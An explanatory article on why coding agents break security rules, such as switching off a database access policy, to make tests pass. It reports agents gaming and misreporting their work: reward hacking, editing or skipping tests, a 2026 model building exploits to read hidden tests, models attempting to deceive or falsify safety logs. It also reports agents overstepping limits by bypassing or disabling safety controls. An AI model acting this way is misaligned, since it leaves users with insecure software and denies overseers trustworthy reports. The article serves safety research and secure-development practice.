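# Why coding agents set security rules aside to finish a task, and whether explicit prohibitions stop them

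## Coding agents, security requirements and instruction files

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges the task done. Examples are Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Each combines a model with a scaffold, the ordinary software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and permissions. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security foundation, reports that in 2026 such tools install packages, use the network and push changes to shared code on their own. Many developers also leave automatic approval on, according to the guide, so the agent acts with the developer's own permissions and little oversight.

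Developers mostly judge a coding agent's work by a visible result, such as passing tests or a working demo. That result is the task goal. Software also has security properties, which specify what it must not allow, such as one customer reading another customer's data. An agent can usually reach the goal without violating these properties. Sometimes, though, a property prevents it from reaching the goal. What the agent does then depends a good deal on how it learns of the property and how much weight it gives a written rule against violating it.

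### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's tool, describes the cycle. The scaffold combines the user's request with other text into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to do something, such as run a shell command. The scaffold carries out the tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

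According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" typically runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. If some tests still fail, the new errors are added to the prompt and the agent tries again.

According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops in an ordinary session when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Asked for a like button, it reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something it believes works. No step in this basic cycle compares the result with a separate list of requirements. The agent decides to stop based on the text accumulated in its prompt, much of which is output from its own commands. The post adds that Claude can verify its own work more easily when the checks are more quantitative. Test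 runs count failures, but few projects have a command that counts how many people can read a stranger's invoices after a change.

### What an ordinary test suite leaves out

A test runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the outcome with the expected one. Most tests check that a feature works, such as a user logging in, opening a page and seeing the right data. A security property, by contrast, covers all the requests that should fail, from anyone and by any route. Only a negative test, which makes a forbidden request and checks that the software refuses it, gives evidence about such a property.

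OWASP recommends adding tests that the software rejects expired tokens, malformed data and similar input, and writing the tests for authorisation (who may do what) by hand. It recommends this partly because agents sometimes make a test suite pass by deleting a failing test or weakening what it checks. It also warns that "100% passing means nothing if the tests assert broken behaviour". This is practitioners' advice and not a measurement, but logically, a suite that checks only that things work will also pass on software that gives access to people who shouldn't have it.

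A hypothetical invoicing app keeps every customer's invoices in one database table. The table's access policy lets a query return only the rows whose owner matches the user identity attached to the query. Shortly before a demo, the developer finds the "My invoices" page empty and asks the agent to fix it. The page is empty because the server sends its query with no identity attached, so no row matches. The database returns zero rows, as the policy requires, and reports no error.

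The agent can fix this properly by passing the signed-in user's identity from the web request, through the code behind the page, to the query. That takes edits in several files and perhaps a failed attempt or two. The agent can also make the invoices appear on the page by switching off the policy on that table, which takes one line.

The existing test creates one user with two invoices, loads the page and checks that both appear. With only one user in the test database, "all the invoices" and "this user's invoices" are the same two rows, so the test passes after either repair. The demo also looks right if its database has only one customer. Once real customers use the page, the one-line repair shows each of them everybody's invoices. One negative test would catch this by adding a second user and checking that her invoice does not appear on the first user's page. Without that test, the agent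 gets the same output after either repair, and the main difference it encounters is the amount of work.

The shortcut can also be hard to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the developer can rewind, but Anthropic notes that it cannot rewind actions on remote systems such as databases. If the agent runs its one-line command directly against a live database, rewinding the files will not turn the policy back on.

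### What an instruction file is and how it reaches the model

Developers usually write rules about the access policy in an instruction file, a text file in the repository (the project's shared folder of code). The scaffold loads this file into the agent's context, the text the model works from. The most common names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories that contain such files. They mostly hold build commands, coding conventions and notes on the project's structure, and seldom mention security. One file can serve several tools. *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (GitHub, 2025) announced that GitHub's coding agent would read AGENTS.md and would still read CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, the files associated with Anthropic's and Google's tools.

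Coding tools load instruction files in different ways, which determines whether the model sees a rule at all. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts a session by reading the CLAUDE.md files in the working directory and every directory above it, and joins them together, outermost first. By default, it reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md there. It loads a CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory only when the agent reads or edits another file in that subdirectory. If a team keeps its database rules in the database folder, an agent that works on the page's code and then switches the policy off from the command line may never open a file in that folder, and so may never receive the rule.

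Codex reads its instruction files once per run. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it starts with a global file in the user's home folder, then reads at most one file per directory from the project's root down to the working directory. If two files conflict, the later one takes precedence because it comes later in the combined prompt. Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, which is 32 KiB unless the developer raises it. In a project with large files, the rules closest to the working directory are therefore most at risk of being left out.

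Codex and Claude Code both deliver instruction files separately from the system prompt, the standing set of instructions that comes before the conversation. Bolin explains that every item in Codex's initial prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, in descending order, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex gathers the "user instructions" from several sources into a message with the user role and places it before the request itself. InfoQ (2026), in a summary of Bolin's post, lists AGENTS.md as part of the input, separate from the system-level instructions. In Claude Code, the contents of CLAUDE.md reach the model as a user message immediately after the system prompt, according to Anthropic's support pages.

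In both tools, therefore, the rule "never disable the access policy" and the request "fix the empty page" have the same formal rank, so the ranking of roles does not settle which should give way. Writing a rule in the repository's instruction file does not raise its rank. A developer can give it a higher rank through a launch option that adds text to Claude Code's system prompt or a Codex setting that sends text with the developer role.

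Cursor gives its users more control over when a rule applies. Cursor's *Rules* explains that the tool places a rule's text at the start of the model's context. It says developers can make a rule apply always, when a matching file is involved, or only when someone mentions it by name. They can also have the agent read a one-line description of the rule and decide whether to load the rest. That last setting is weak for a security rule, because the agent has to recognize that the rule is relevant before reading its full text.

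### Why it is text and not a permission

A coding agent may ignore a rule in an instruction file, even one written in capitals. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially where instructions are vague or conflict. Cursor calls its rules "system-level instructions" but warns that "AI guidance should not be your only security control".

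The two mechanisms act at different points. A permission setting works in the scaffold, between the model's tool call and its execution, so if the settings deny a command, the scaffold does not run it. An instruction file works earlier, and only as part of the text from which the model generates its next tool call. A rule in the file may make the one-line switch less likely, but if the model produces that line anyway, the file cannot stop the scaffold from running it. Anthropic therefore tells developers who need an action blocked every time to use a check or permission limit that applies regardless of the model's output.

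Sharma calls instruction files "passive text" for this reason, and *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation that putting a rule in the file does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. OWASP also warns that the agent can modify the file, and advises teams to review changes to it as strictly as changes to the system that builds and deploys their code.

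### Prohibitions, and the ways an agent can break one

A prohibition is a written rule that names an action the agent must not take. Real instruction files contain many of them. Sharma reproduces part of the file for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, in which two rules use NEVER in capitals. One forbids running tests while there are compilation errors, and the other forbids a particular build command outright. Those rules protect a workflow, but the sample file in OpenAI's documentation has one closer to security, which forbids rotating API keys (the secret strings that let programs use a service) without notifying the security channel.

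Most of the time, a prohibition doesn't affect the agent's work, because the agent had no reason to do the forbidden thing. It matters when there is a goal conflict, a situation in which the easiest or the only way to reach the task goal breaks a rule or a security property. The invoices page is a goal conflict of the "easiest" kind, because the agent can obey the rule and still repair the page properly with some extra edits. If the sign-in code belonged to another team and the agent had no access to it, the agent might have no way to attach the user's identity. Switching off the policy would then be the only way to fill the page, and obeying the rule would mean failing the task. A study that tests agents on the milder kind of conflict may have little bearing on the harsher kind.

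Sharma distinguishes two ways an agent can break a rule. In an omission, the agent did not notice the rule or did not apply it. In an override, the agent registered the rule but put another aim first, such as finishing the task. Sharma also counts it as an override when an agent follows the coding habits it finds in nearby files over the documented guidance. Sharma treats rules that are missing or too vague to act on as a separate case, in which the agent has not disobeyed anything. The distinction is useful but rests on light evidence. Sharma arrived at it by inspecting the editor's file and asking an agent how it would handle typical tasks, and presents the results as exploratory examples, which do not show how often omissions or overrides happen.

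In the invoicing app, the agent could have written the same line of code in any of three situations. It may have had no rule about the policy. It may have had the rule in a long context but never connected it with the empty page. Or it may have noted the rule and gone ahead because the demo was about to start. A reviewer cannot tell which from the finished change, and would have to read the session record or run the task again with different wording.

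Wording matters because rules that sound equally strict can require very different things. "Validate input" is a common security instruction, but it is not a prohibition, and it doesn't specify which input to check, against what standard or at what point. As a result, neither the agent nor a reviewer can easily tell whether the agent complied. Anthropic advises making instructions in CLAUDE.md files concrete enough to verify, for example by naming the test command to run before committing instead of just asking for changes to be tested. "Validate input" also doesn't address the empty page, because an agent could check every field on every form and still switch the access policy off in the same session.

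The rule "Never disable the access policy" does apply here. It names the action, and a reviewer can search the change for it. But it has two weaknesses. First, an agent can follow it literally and still cause the leak, for example by rewriting the policy to admit everyone or by connecting through an administrator's account that the policy does not cover. Second, the rule forbids one fix without offering another, so an agent that cannot find the proper repair still has an empty page and a request to fix it.

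The rule "Never disable the access policy; if it blocks you, stop and report" makes a report of failure an acceptable way to finish. The loop already allows this, because Bolin describes every turn as ending in a message to the user, which may be a follow-up question or an announcement of success. The drawback is that the agent may stop too soon. The invoices page has a proper fix, and a developer would be unhappy to come back to a report instead of a working page. The rule also works only if the agent can tell when the policy is blocking it. Here the database returned an empty result and no error, so a careful author would add that an empty result may mean the policy is working.

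## The view that the task goal outweighs the safety rule

One explanation of the one-line repair to the invoices page is that the agent registered the rule but overrode it to get the page working. The strongest argument for this explanation is that the tests and the demo succeed after either repair, so obeying the rule requires extra edits and adds some risk of failure without benefiting the task. An agent guided only by the result would always take the shortcut, so an agent that obeys must be giving some weight to the rule itself.

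### A weighted choice

A small model shows how much weight a rule needs. It is illustrative: its numbers come from no measurement, and real agents may not work this way. Suppose the agent picks the action with the highest value of

P(pass) − effort − L × violation

P(pass) is the chance that the action leads to passing tests, and effort is how much work the action takes, measured on the same scale. Violation is 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. L is the weight the agent gives the rule.

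Passing the user's identity through the code has a 0.70 chance of working and an effort penalty of 0.10, so it scores 0.60. Switching off the policy has a 0.95 chance of working and a penalty of 0.02, so it scores 0.93 − L, where L is the weight of the safety rule. Switching off the policy therefore scores higher whenever L is below 0.33. If L is 0.5, it scores only 0.43, and the agent follows the rule.

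Now suppose the agent tries the proper repair a couple of times and the page stays empty. Those failures are evidence that the repair is harder than it looked, so its P(pass) falls to 0.30, its score falls to 0.20, and the threshold for L rises to 0.73. The rule's weight of 0.5 is now too low to stop the agent from breaking it, although the rule's wording and weight have not changed and the agent has not forgotten it. The view's most distinctive prediction is that an agent can follow a rule on an easy task and break the same rule when the task is hard.

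The same arithmetic covers some other situations from the invoicing example.

| Situation | Best option within the rule | Shortcut before the penalty | Shortcut wins if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.60 (proper repair) | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| After failed attempts | 0.20 (proper repair) | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Proper repair impossible | 0.00 (stop) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Proper repair impossible, but a report is worth 0.50 | 0.50 (stop and report) | 0.93 | 0.43 |
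| First attempt, with a negative test in the suite | 0.60 (proper repair) | 0.03 | no value of L |

If the agent has no access to the sign-in code, it will follow the rule only if it gives the rule a weight of more than 0.93. Telling the agent to stop and report when the policy blocks it can lower that threshold to 0.43, provided the agent treats a report as half as good as a working page. If it values a report at more than 0.60, it will stop before trying the proper repair. The last row assumes that a negative test catches the leak and cuts the shortcut's P(pass) to 0.05. The agent then rejects the shortcut even if it gives the rule no weight, because the measure of success now includes the security property.

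In this account, the rule is a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. A hard limit instead removes the shortcut before the agent compares its options, which is equivalent to making L infinite. Failed attempts still lower the score of the proper repair, but they never bring the shortcut back, so the agent ends with an empty page or a report. The drawback is that the agent also refuses when breaking the rule would be sensible, such as on a throwaway database with no real customers.

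Even a hard limit applies only to actions that the agent recognises as violations. An agent might rewrite the policy to admit everyone and count that as half a violation, or as none. If the rule is treated as a penalty, counting half a violation halves the penalty and doubles the threshold on the first attempt from 0.33 to 0.66. If the rule is treated as a hard limit, the agent might not apply it at all. Language models also sample their actions from a range of probable ones, so a real agent near a threshold would obey only some of the time.

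### How training on test results could lower the weight

Nothing in the model explains why L should be low. One plausible cause is reinforcement learning, in which an AI model attempts many tasks and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that many developers regard whether code passes a test suite as the most reliable reward for software engineering tasks, and that automated pipelines can build and run such tests at scale. It also warns of false positives, in which an incorrect solution passes. These include reward hacking, in which the AI model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

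A reward of this kind could favour the shortcut. GRPO, a common training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose half the attempts use the proper repair and half use the shortcut, with the same pass rates as in the weighted choice, 70% and 95%. The average reward is then 0.825, and the proper repair averages 0.125 below it while the shortcut averages 0.125 above. Training therefore makes the shortcut more common, then repeats the process on the new mix. The reward contains no term for the violation, so only what the model learned elsewhere supports obeying the rule.

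A developer can add a security term to the reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) weights tests at 0.6 and security at 0.4, and measures security with Bandit, a program that scans Python code for insecure patterns. In its small pilot, however, Bandit found no insecure patterns in any generated program, so the security term was always 1.0 and had no effect on which programs scored higher. A scanner of code patterns would probably also fail to detect that an agent had switched off a policy in the database.

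Test-based selection sometimes rewards lost security checks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined recorded sessions that other developers had used to train an open coding agent. The developers had kept each session because its code change passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these changes alongside the reference fixes, and 19.4% gave a different answer on a case that the task description mentioned. A language model reviewed those changes and judged 60 of them, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes.

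One of the wrong fixes removed the checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method from the part of a login system that issues access tokens. In a second training set, where the rate was 5.4%, another fix sent a cookie to every subdomain of a site despite a setting meant to prevent that. Both changes had passed their tests, and the training data presented them as good work. But no person checked the labels, and most of the wrong fixes that Rajan describes have nothing to do with security. The data also don't show why an agent wrote a wrong fix, and it may have dropped a check by mistake.

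Agents in training also take shortcuts that are harder to explain as mistakes. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, measured several of these before its developers added defences. Agents read the project's history, where the answer may be stored, in 4.6–20.5% of cases. They edited test files in 2.4–19.4% and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. The developers responded by restricting what agents could access, for example by withholding the tests until grading and blocking network access.

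It is less clear how much a leaky test suite changes the model trained on it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared models rewarded by a benchmark's original tests, about three per task, with models rewarded by roughly a hundred stricter tests per task. Rajan reports a 0.20-point difference on held-out evaluation, which gives little support to the idea that weak tests do great damage. The experiment used small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and only 400 training steps, and Rajan limits the paper's claims to that scale.

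Whether a learned shortcut spreads to new situations seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models then hacked more often with or without a prompt to do so, while Qwen models hacked more often only when prompted.

### Training prompts that forbid or permit the hack

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) is the main experiment on what such training can lead to. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were open to reward hacking. The models learned of the loopholes from their prompts or from synthetic documents added to earlier training. Models that learned to hack then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations, according to the summary by Golechha, Black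 and Bloom (2026) in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication from the UK AI Security Institute. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that the misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals.

When the training prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not become misaligned more broadly. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. One version of the prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

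Asking the models not to hack did not prevent it. In the replication's main experiments with prompts, which reused Anthropic's wording, the system prompt described the loopholes and explicitly asked the model not to use them. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and all of them learned to hack under most training settings. The models earned 4.0 points for passing the training tests and 1.0 for a correctly formatted chain of reasoning, but nothing for heeding the request.

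A further comparison used six prompts on the smallest model, ranging from requests to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack under all six, and fastest under the prompts that favoured hacking. If the model weighs the rule against the task goal, the prohibition may have carried some weight at first, which training then reduced because attempts that ignored the rule scored higher. A prompt that permits hacking would avoid that effect, because the model would not be rewarded for disobedience. This is an interpretation, and the replication did not directly measure the weight of a rule.

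Later findings are more consistent on hacking than on its wider effects. Golechha and colleagues found consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment, with large differences between models and evaluations, and saw no clear benefit from prompts that permitted hacking. Jose and Stastny did see a benefit when they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, a set-up based on the benchmark ImpossibleBench. With permission in the prompt, models that hacked scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises a different objection in its subtitle, that common interventions can hide such misalignment behind contextual triggers.

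Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly and under adversarial challenge. But after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than models without that preparation, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 in separate runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated view of a norm may therefore be a poor guide to how later training will affect the model. A developer who asks an agent whether it takes the access policy seriously should not put much trust in the answer.

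For security rules, the reward hacking matters more than the broad misalignment, because an agent can disable an access policy without having harmful goals. The experiments are good evidence that a written request not to take an action may not stop a model from learning it if training rewards it often enough. They are weaker evidence about how a released agent treats a prohibition in an instruction file. In the experiments, the model read the request during training, usually alongside a description of the loopholes, and was repeatedly rewarded for breaking it. A released agent reads the instruction file after training, and the file may prohibit an action that training never rewarded.

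### Cheating in a 2026 model

Models from 2026 still exploit the way evaluators score their work. In June, the independent AI testing organisation METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

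This behaviour made the main result almost meaningless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR counts cheating as failure, as it normally does, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it discards the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the informative long tasks have no data left. When it counts cheating as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

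*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card, the document released with the model, acknowledges instances of cheating. METR adds that the incidents OpenAI shared with it included a higher rate of attempts to deceive or to get around restrictions. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

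When a model builds an exploit to read hidden tests, it is hard to explain this as overlooking a rule, because the exploit takes several steps, all directed at the score. The hidden tests were also off limits in much the same sense as another customer's invoices. But METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs that no instruction mentioned, so some of the cheating may have broken no stated rule. METR also believes that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence the rate of cheating. Its result shows a recent model pursuing the score by means its evaluators did not want, but does not measure how often the model would break a written security rule.

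### What users report

User reports show that agents also bypass security controls outside laboratories. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. In 88 of these (1.3%), the agent bypassed or disabled a safety or security control in order to proceed. These cases are similar to the invoicing example, though they cover all kinds of agents and controls. In another 127 reports (1.9%), the agent appeared to succeed but did not achieve what the user wanted. In one, an agent asked to make failing tests pass had marked them to be skipped.

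The 1.3% figure is a share of complaints. Calculating how often agents bypass controls would require the number of tasks in which they could have done so, and nobody posts about the sessions where they didn't. People tend to post about what is unusual or frustrating. They can also report only what they notice, and a developer whose page works has no reason to look at the access policy. The language model also missed some cases because its settings favoured precision. In a validation sample, it found about two thirds of the failures that human annotators identified.

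Changes in these shares are also hard to interpret. Over the 18 months, the share of reports about agents departing from instructions or plans fell from 31.43% to 20.65%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions. But the share would also fall if other complaints grew faster, and reports of agents running too long or using too many resources did increase.

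The same researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, giving them written scenarios and asking whether the same thing had happened to them. Of the 17 people who rated the scenarios about bypassed controls, 5 said that it had. That group is too small to give a general rate, and someone who has seen a failure once may have completed any number of tasks without it. Across all 23 kinds of failure, the order of frequency on Reddit had almost no correlation with the order in the survey (0.031, where 1 is perfect agreement), so what users report can differ greatly from what they experience. The participants rated bypassed controls among the most serious failures, at 4.24 out of 5, and among those that are hard to notice. Bypassed controls may therefore be under-reported, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

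### Whether the agent is optimising during a session

A critic could accept all of this evidence and still reject the claim that the agent weighs the task against the rule. On this objection, training optimises, but the finished model only generates text, and nothing in a session needs to compare scores. The objection draws heavily on Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which concerns the family of training methods that includes GRPO. In these methods, the reward determines how strongly the training program reinforces an attempt. A developer's session contains no reward. The agent may switch off an access policy simply because similar steps led to passing tests in training. It need not be what the essay calls a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

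This is a fair point about mechanism, but the weighted choice doesn't require the agent to calculate. L can stand for how readily the agent gives up a rule as the alternatives get worse, whatever produces that tendency. An agent that weighs its options would still behave differently from one with a fixed habit. How often it took the shortcut would depend on how hard the proper repair was and how it expected the result to be judged, while an agent with a fixed habit would take the shortcut about as often regardless of either.

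In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the part about beliefs. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on synthetic documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of Python code and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers subtract the second copy's rate of using the style from the first's. A positive gap means the model uses the style more when the grader rewards it, and a negative gap means it uses the style more when the other authority prefers it.

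They repeated this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero.

Another test used a rule much like a prohibition: the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then complete its coding task only with that tool. Copies of the early version behaved similarly whichever belief they held. In the late version, honesty depended heavily on whether the documents had described the grader as rewarding honesty or as rewarding task completion at all costs. Both late copies had been through the same reinforcement learning, so a fixed habit from that stage does not explain the difference.

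This answers the objection for some models, but others may still act from habit. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can hack from a narrow learned habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about rewards. Their o3 versions were also unfinished. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI compared a late unfinished version with the released model. In a scenario that pressed the model to falsify safety logs, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Later training can evidently strengthen a norm a great deal, at least in that scenario. OpenAI had not yet established whether the model had acquired better motives or had learned not to put its reasoning about oversight into words.

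The same post reports that explicit reasoning about graders and oversight became more common during o3's reinforcement learning, including speculation about hidden tests on a coding task. But reviewers confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations. Coding agents therefore seldom state this reasoning in actual use, although a model can act on a belief about grading without stating it.

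Why the agent takes the shortcut affects what a written rule can do. If the shortcut is a habit, a rule that names the action might interrupt it by changing the context from the one in which the agent learned it. If the agent acts on what it expects someone to check, the rule works only to the extent that the agent expects a check, and "never disable the access policy" doesn't indicate that there will be one.

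## The view that the rule was missing or went unnoticed

A missing or unnoticed rule can explain much of the insecure code that agents write, without any conflict between the task and a rule. An agent that weighs finishing the task against breaking a rule applies no penalty for a violation it doesn't recognise, so it takes the shortcut however much weight it gives the rule. It may miss the violation because nobody stated the requirement, because the request only implied it, or because the rule was somewhere in a long context and the agent never connected it with the task.

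In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked an agent to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a Python web framework. The secure version runs a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so that the response takes about as long as any other. The agent's version returned immediately, which lets an attacker time the responses and work out which usernames exist. It otherwise worked correctly. The dummy check would have taken little extra code, so the agent had almost nothing to gain by leaving it out and most likely never considered timing.

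### What instruction files leave out

The instruction file is the obvious place for developers to write down their security requirements. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories and labelled a random sample of 332 by hand. Of the sampled files, 75.9% covered testing, 63.0% covered build and run commands, and 14.8% mentioned security. Voria and colleagues quote figures from an earlier version of the study, which gave 62.3% for build and run commands and 14.5% for security. The security figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the revision makes no practical difference.

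About 85% of these files therefore give the agent no security guidance. The share that contain a security prohibition is probably well below 15%, because security guidance also includes general considerations and best practices. But the researchers looked only at files in each repository's root directory, so they did not count rules in subdirectories or rules that developers type into requests. They also studied only public GitHub projects with at least five stars, and companies may write different files for private code.

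The study gives less support to the idea that rules get lost inside the file. The median file is about a page long, with 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for GitHub Copilot and 335.5 for Codex. Files tend to grow because developers add more than they delete, and one had 329 lines in 74 sections. A standard readability formula rated most files difficult, but it penalises technical vocabulary, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.19) with a human inspector's ratings. A rule is more likely to get lost among the source code and command output that accumulate during a session.

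### Code that works and code that is also secure

Several benchmarks measure how often agents write insecure code when nobody has asked for security. They run separate functional and security tests on the same solution. An early example, BaxBench (Vero et al., 2025), has 392 tasks in which a model writes the complete server side of a web application. According to *MACGen* (2026), which used the benchmark, the evaluation first sends the running application ordinary requests and then attacks it with exploits written by experts.

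BaxBench tasks start from an empty project, whereas coding agents usually work on existing code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve generated code, places the shift to repositories and agents in 2025. SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, is part of that shift and has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task is built around a feature that human developers first wrote insecurely and later repaired. The researchers took the code from before the repair, removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. The security tests came from the developers' repairs, and people checked that each test targeted a security property rather than one way of coding it.

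Of the twelve combinations of scaffold and model, SWE-agent (an open scaffold) with Claude 4 Sonnet completed the most tasks. It produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. Across all twelve, the share of tasks with working code ranged from 12.9% to 57.0%, and the share with code that was also secure ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%.

Newer models complete more tasks, but most of their working code is still insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 450 tasks in seven programming languages, running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and the other five, including Claude Fable 5, in Claude Code. The tasks came from 150 real vulnerabilities and required the agent to fill in a function, rewrite whole files or rebuild a larger part of the project. In one task, the agent had to write the part of a program that attaches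 disks, where careless code would let an attacker run commands. The specification described what the disk command should do but not how to launch it safely. The security tests checked whether attacks on the running program succeeded.

Depending on the model, 73.6% to 91.3% of solutions worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and were secure. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the combined measure. Dividing the highest combined score by the lowest share of working solutions gives about a third, so for every model, at least about two thirds of the working solutions failed the security tests.

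These figures don't mean that most code written by agents is exploitable, because both benchmarks consist of tasks on which people had already made a security mistake. Wu and colleagues also deliberately favoured vulnerabilities with long repairs in large projects. An agent writing an ordinary settings page has fewer chances to make such mistakes. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and languages, so the rise from 11.8% to 25.1% is not a reliable measure of progress between generations of models.

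Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never secured code against a vulnerability that depended on an unstated policy, which fits well with the view that the requirement went unnoticed. For example, a developer might request a "My invoices" page without specifying whether the company's accountant may see every customer's invoices. An agent can infer from general knowledge that it should check passwords carefully, but it can't infer a decision that the developer hasn't recorded anywhere.

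Agents produced a smaller share of working solutions on larger tasks, but security did not decline. If agents were giving up security to get difficult code working, security should have declined as the tasks grew. This is only indirect evidence against that explanation, because the secure version of a larger task need not be harder to get working than the insecure one. The tasks may have involved little conflict between security and getting the code working, whatever their size.

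More direct evidence comes from what agents look at. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a study of how the surrounding repository affects the security of generated code, reports that agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of their recorded sessions. Most of their searches were about functionality. Their code was more often secure when they had seen the safeguard, as this view predicts. However, the comparison wasn't controlled. An agent that searches more carefully may also write more carefully, and some safeguards may be easier both to find and to use.

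Reading more of the project can also mislead an agent if the existing code is insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines how the security of surrounding code affects what agents write, and its title indicates that they reproduce existing flaws. When a security requirement is unstated, insecure code can therefore become the agent's main guide.

All these figures depend on how the code was tested. *A.S.E 2.0* compared automatic scans for insecure code patterns with real attacks on 28,984 working pieces of code, and the two methods disagreed on 36.8% of them. The scans missed 40% of the code that the attacks broke. SusVibes and Wu and colleagues' benchmark both avoid the weakness of scans by running their tests against working software. But passing such a test shows only that the code resisted the attacks tried. When *A.S.E 2.0* varied its attacks, they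 broke 7.3% of the code that had survived the original ones.

### When someone states the requirement

If agents write insecure code because nobody asked for secure code, asking for it should fix most of the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested this on SusVibes with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In their main experiments, agents already received a short, general reminder to consider security, separate from the feature descriptions. They then tried two stronger prompts. One asked the agent to choose the most relevant weaknesses from a standard catalogue before coding. The other named the type of weakness the task was designed to expose and told the agent to avoid it.

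| Security guidance | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent lists likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Naming the weakness helped little. Across 186 tasks, the number of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 22 to 28, while the number that worked at all fell from 106 to 103. Each task had only one attempt per prompt, so chance could account for some of the difference. With the weakness named, nearly three quarters of the working solutions were still insecure.

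The comparison has no condition without a reminder, so it can't show what effect the general reminder had. Wu and colleagues' agents received no reminder in their specifications, but they were newer models working on different tasks, so comparing their 16.4–25.1% with the 11.8% from SusVibes can't show the effect either.

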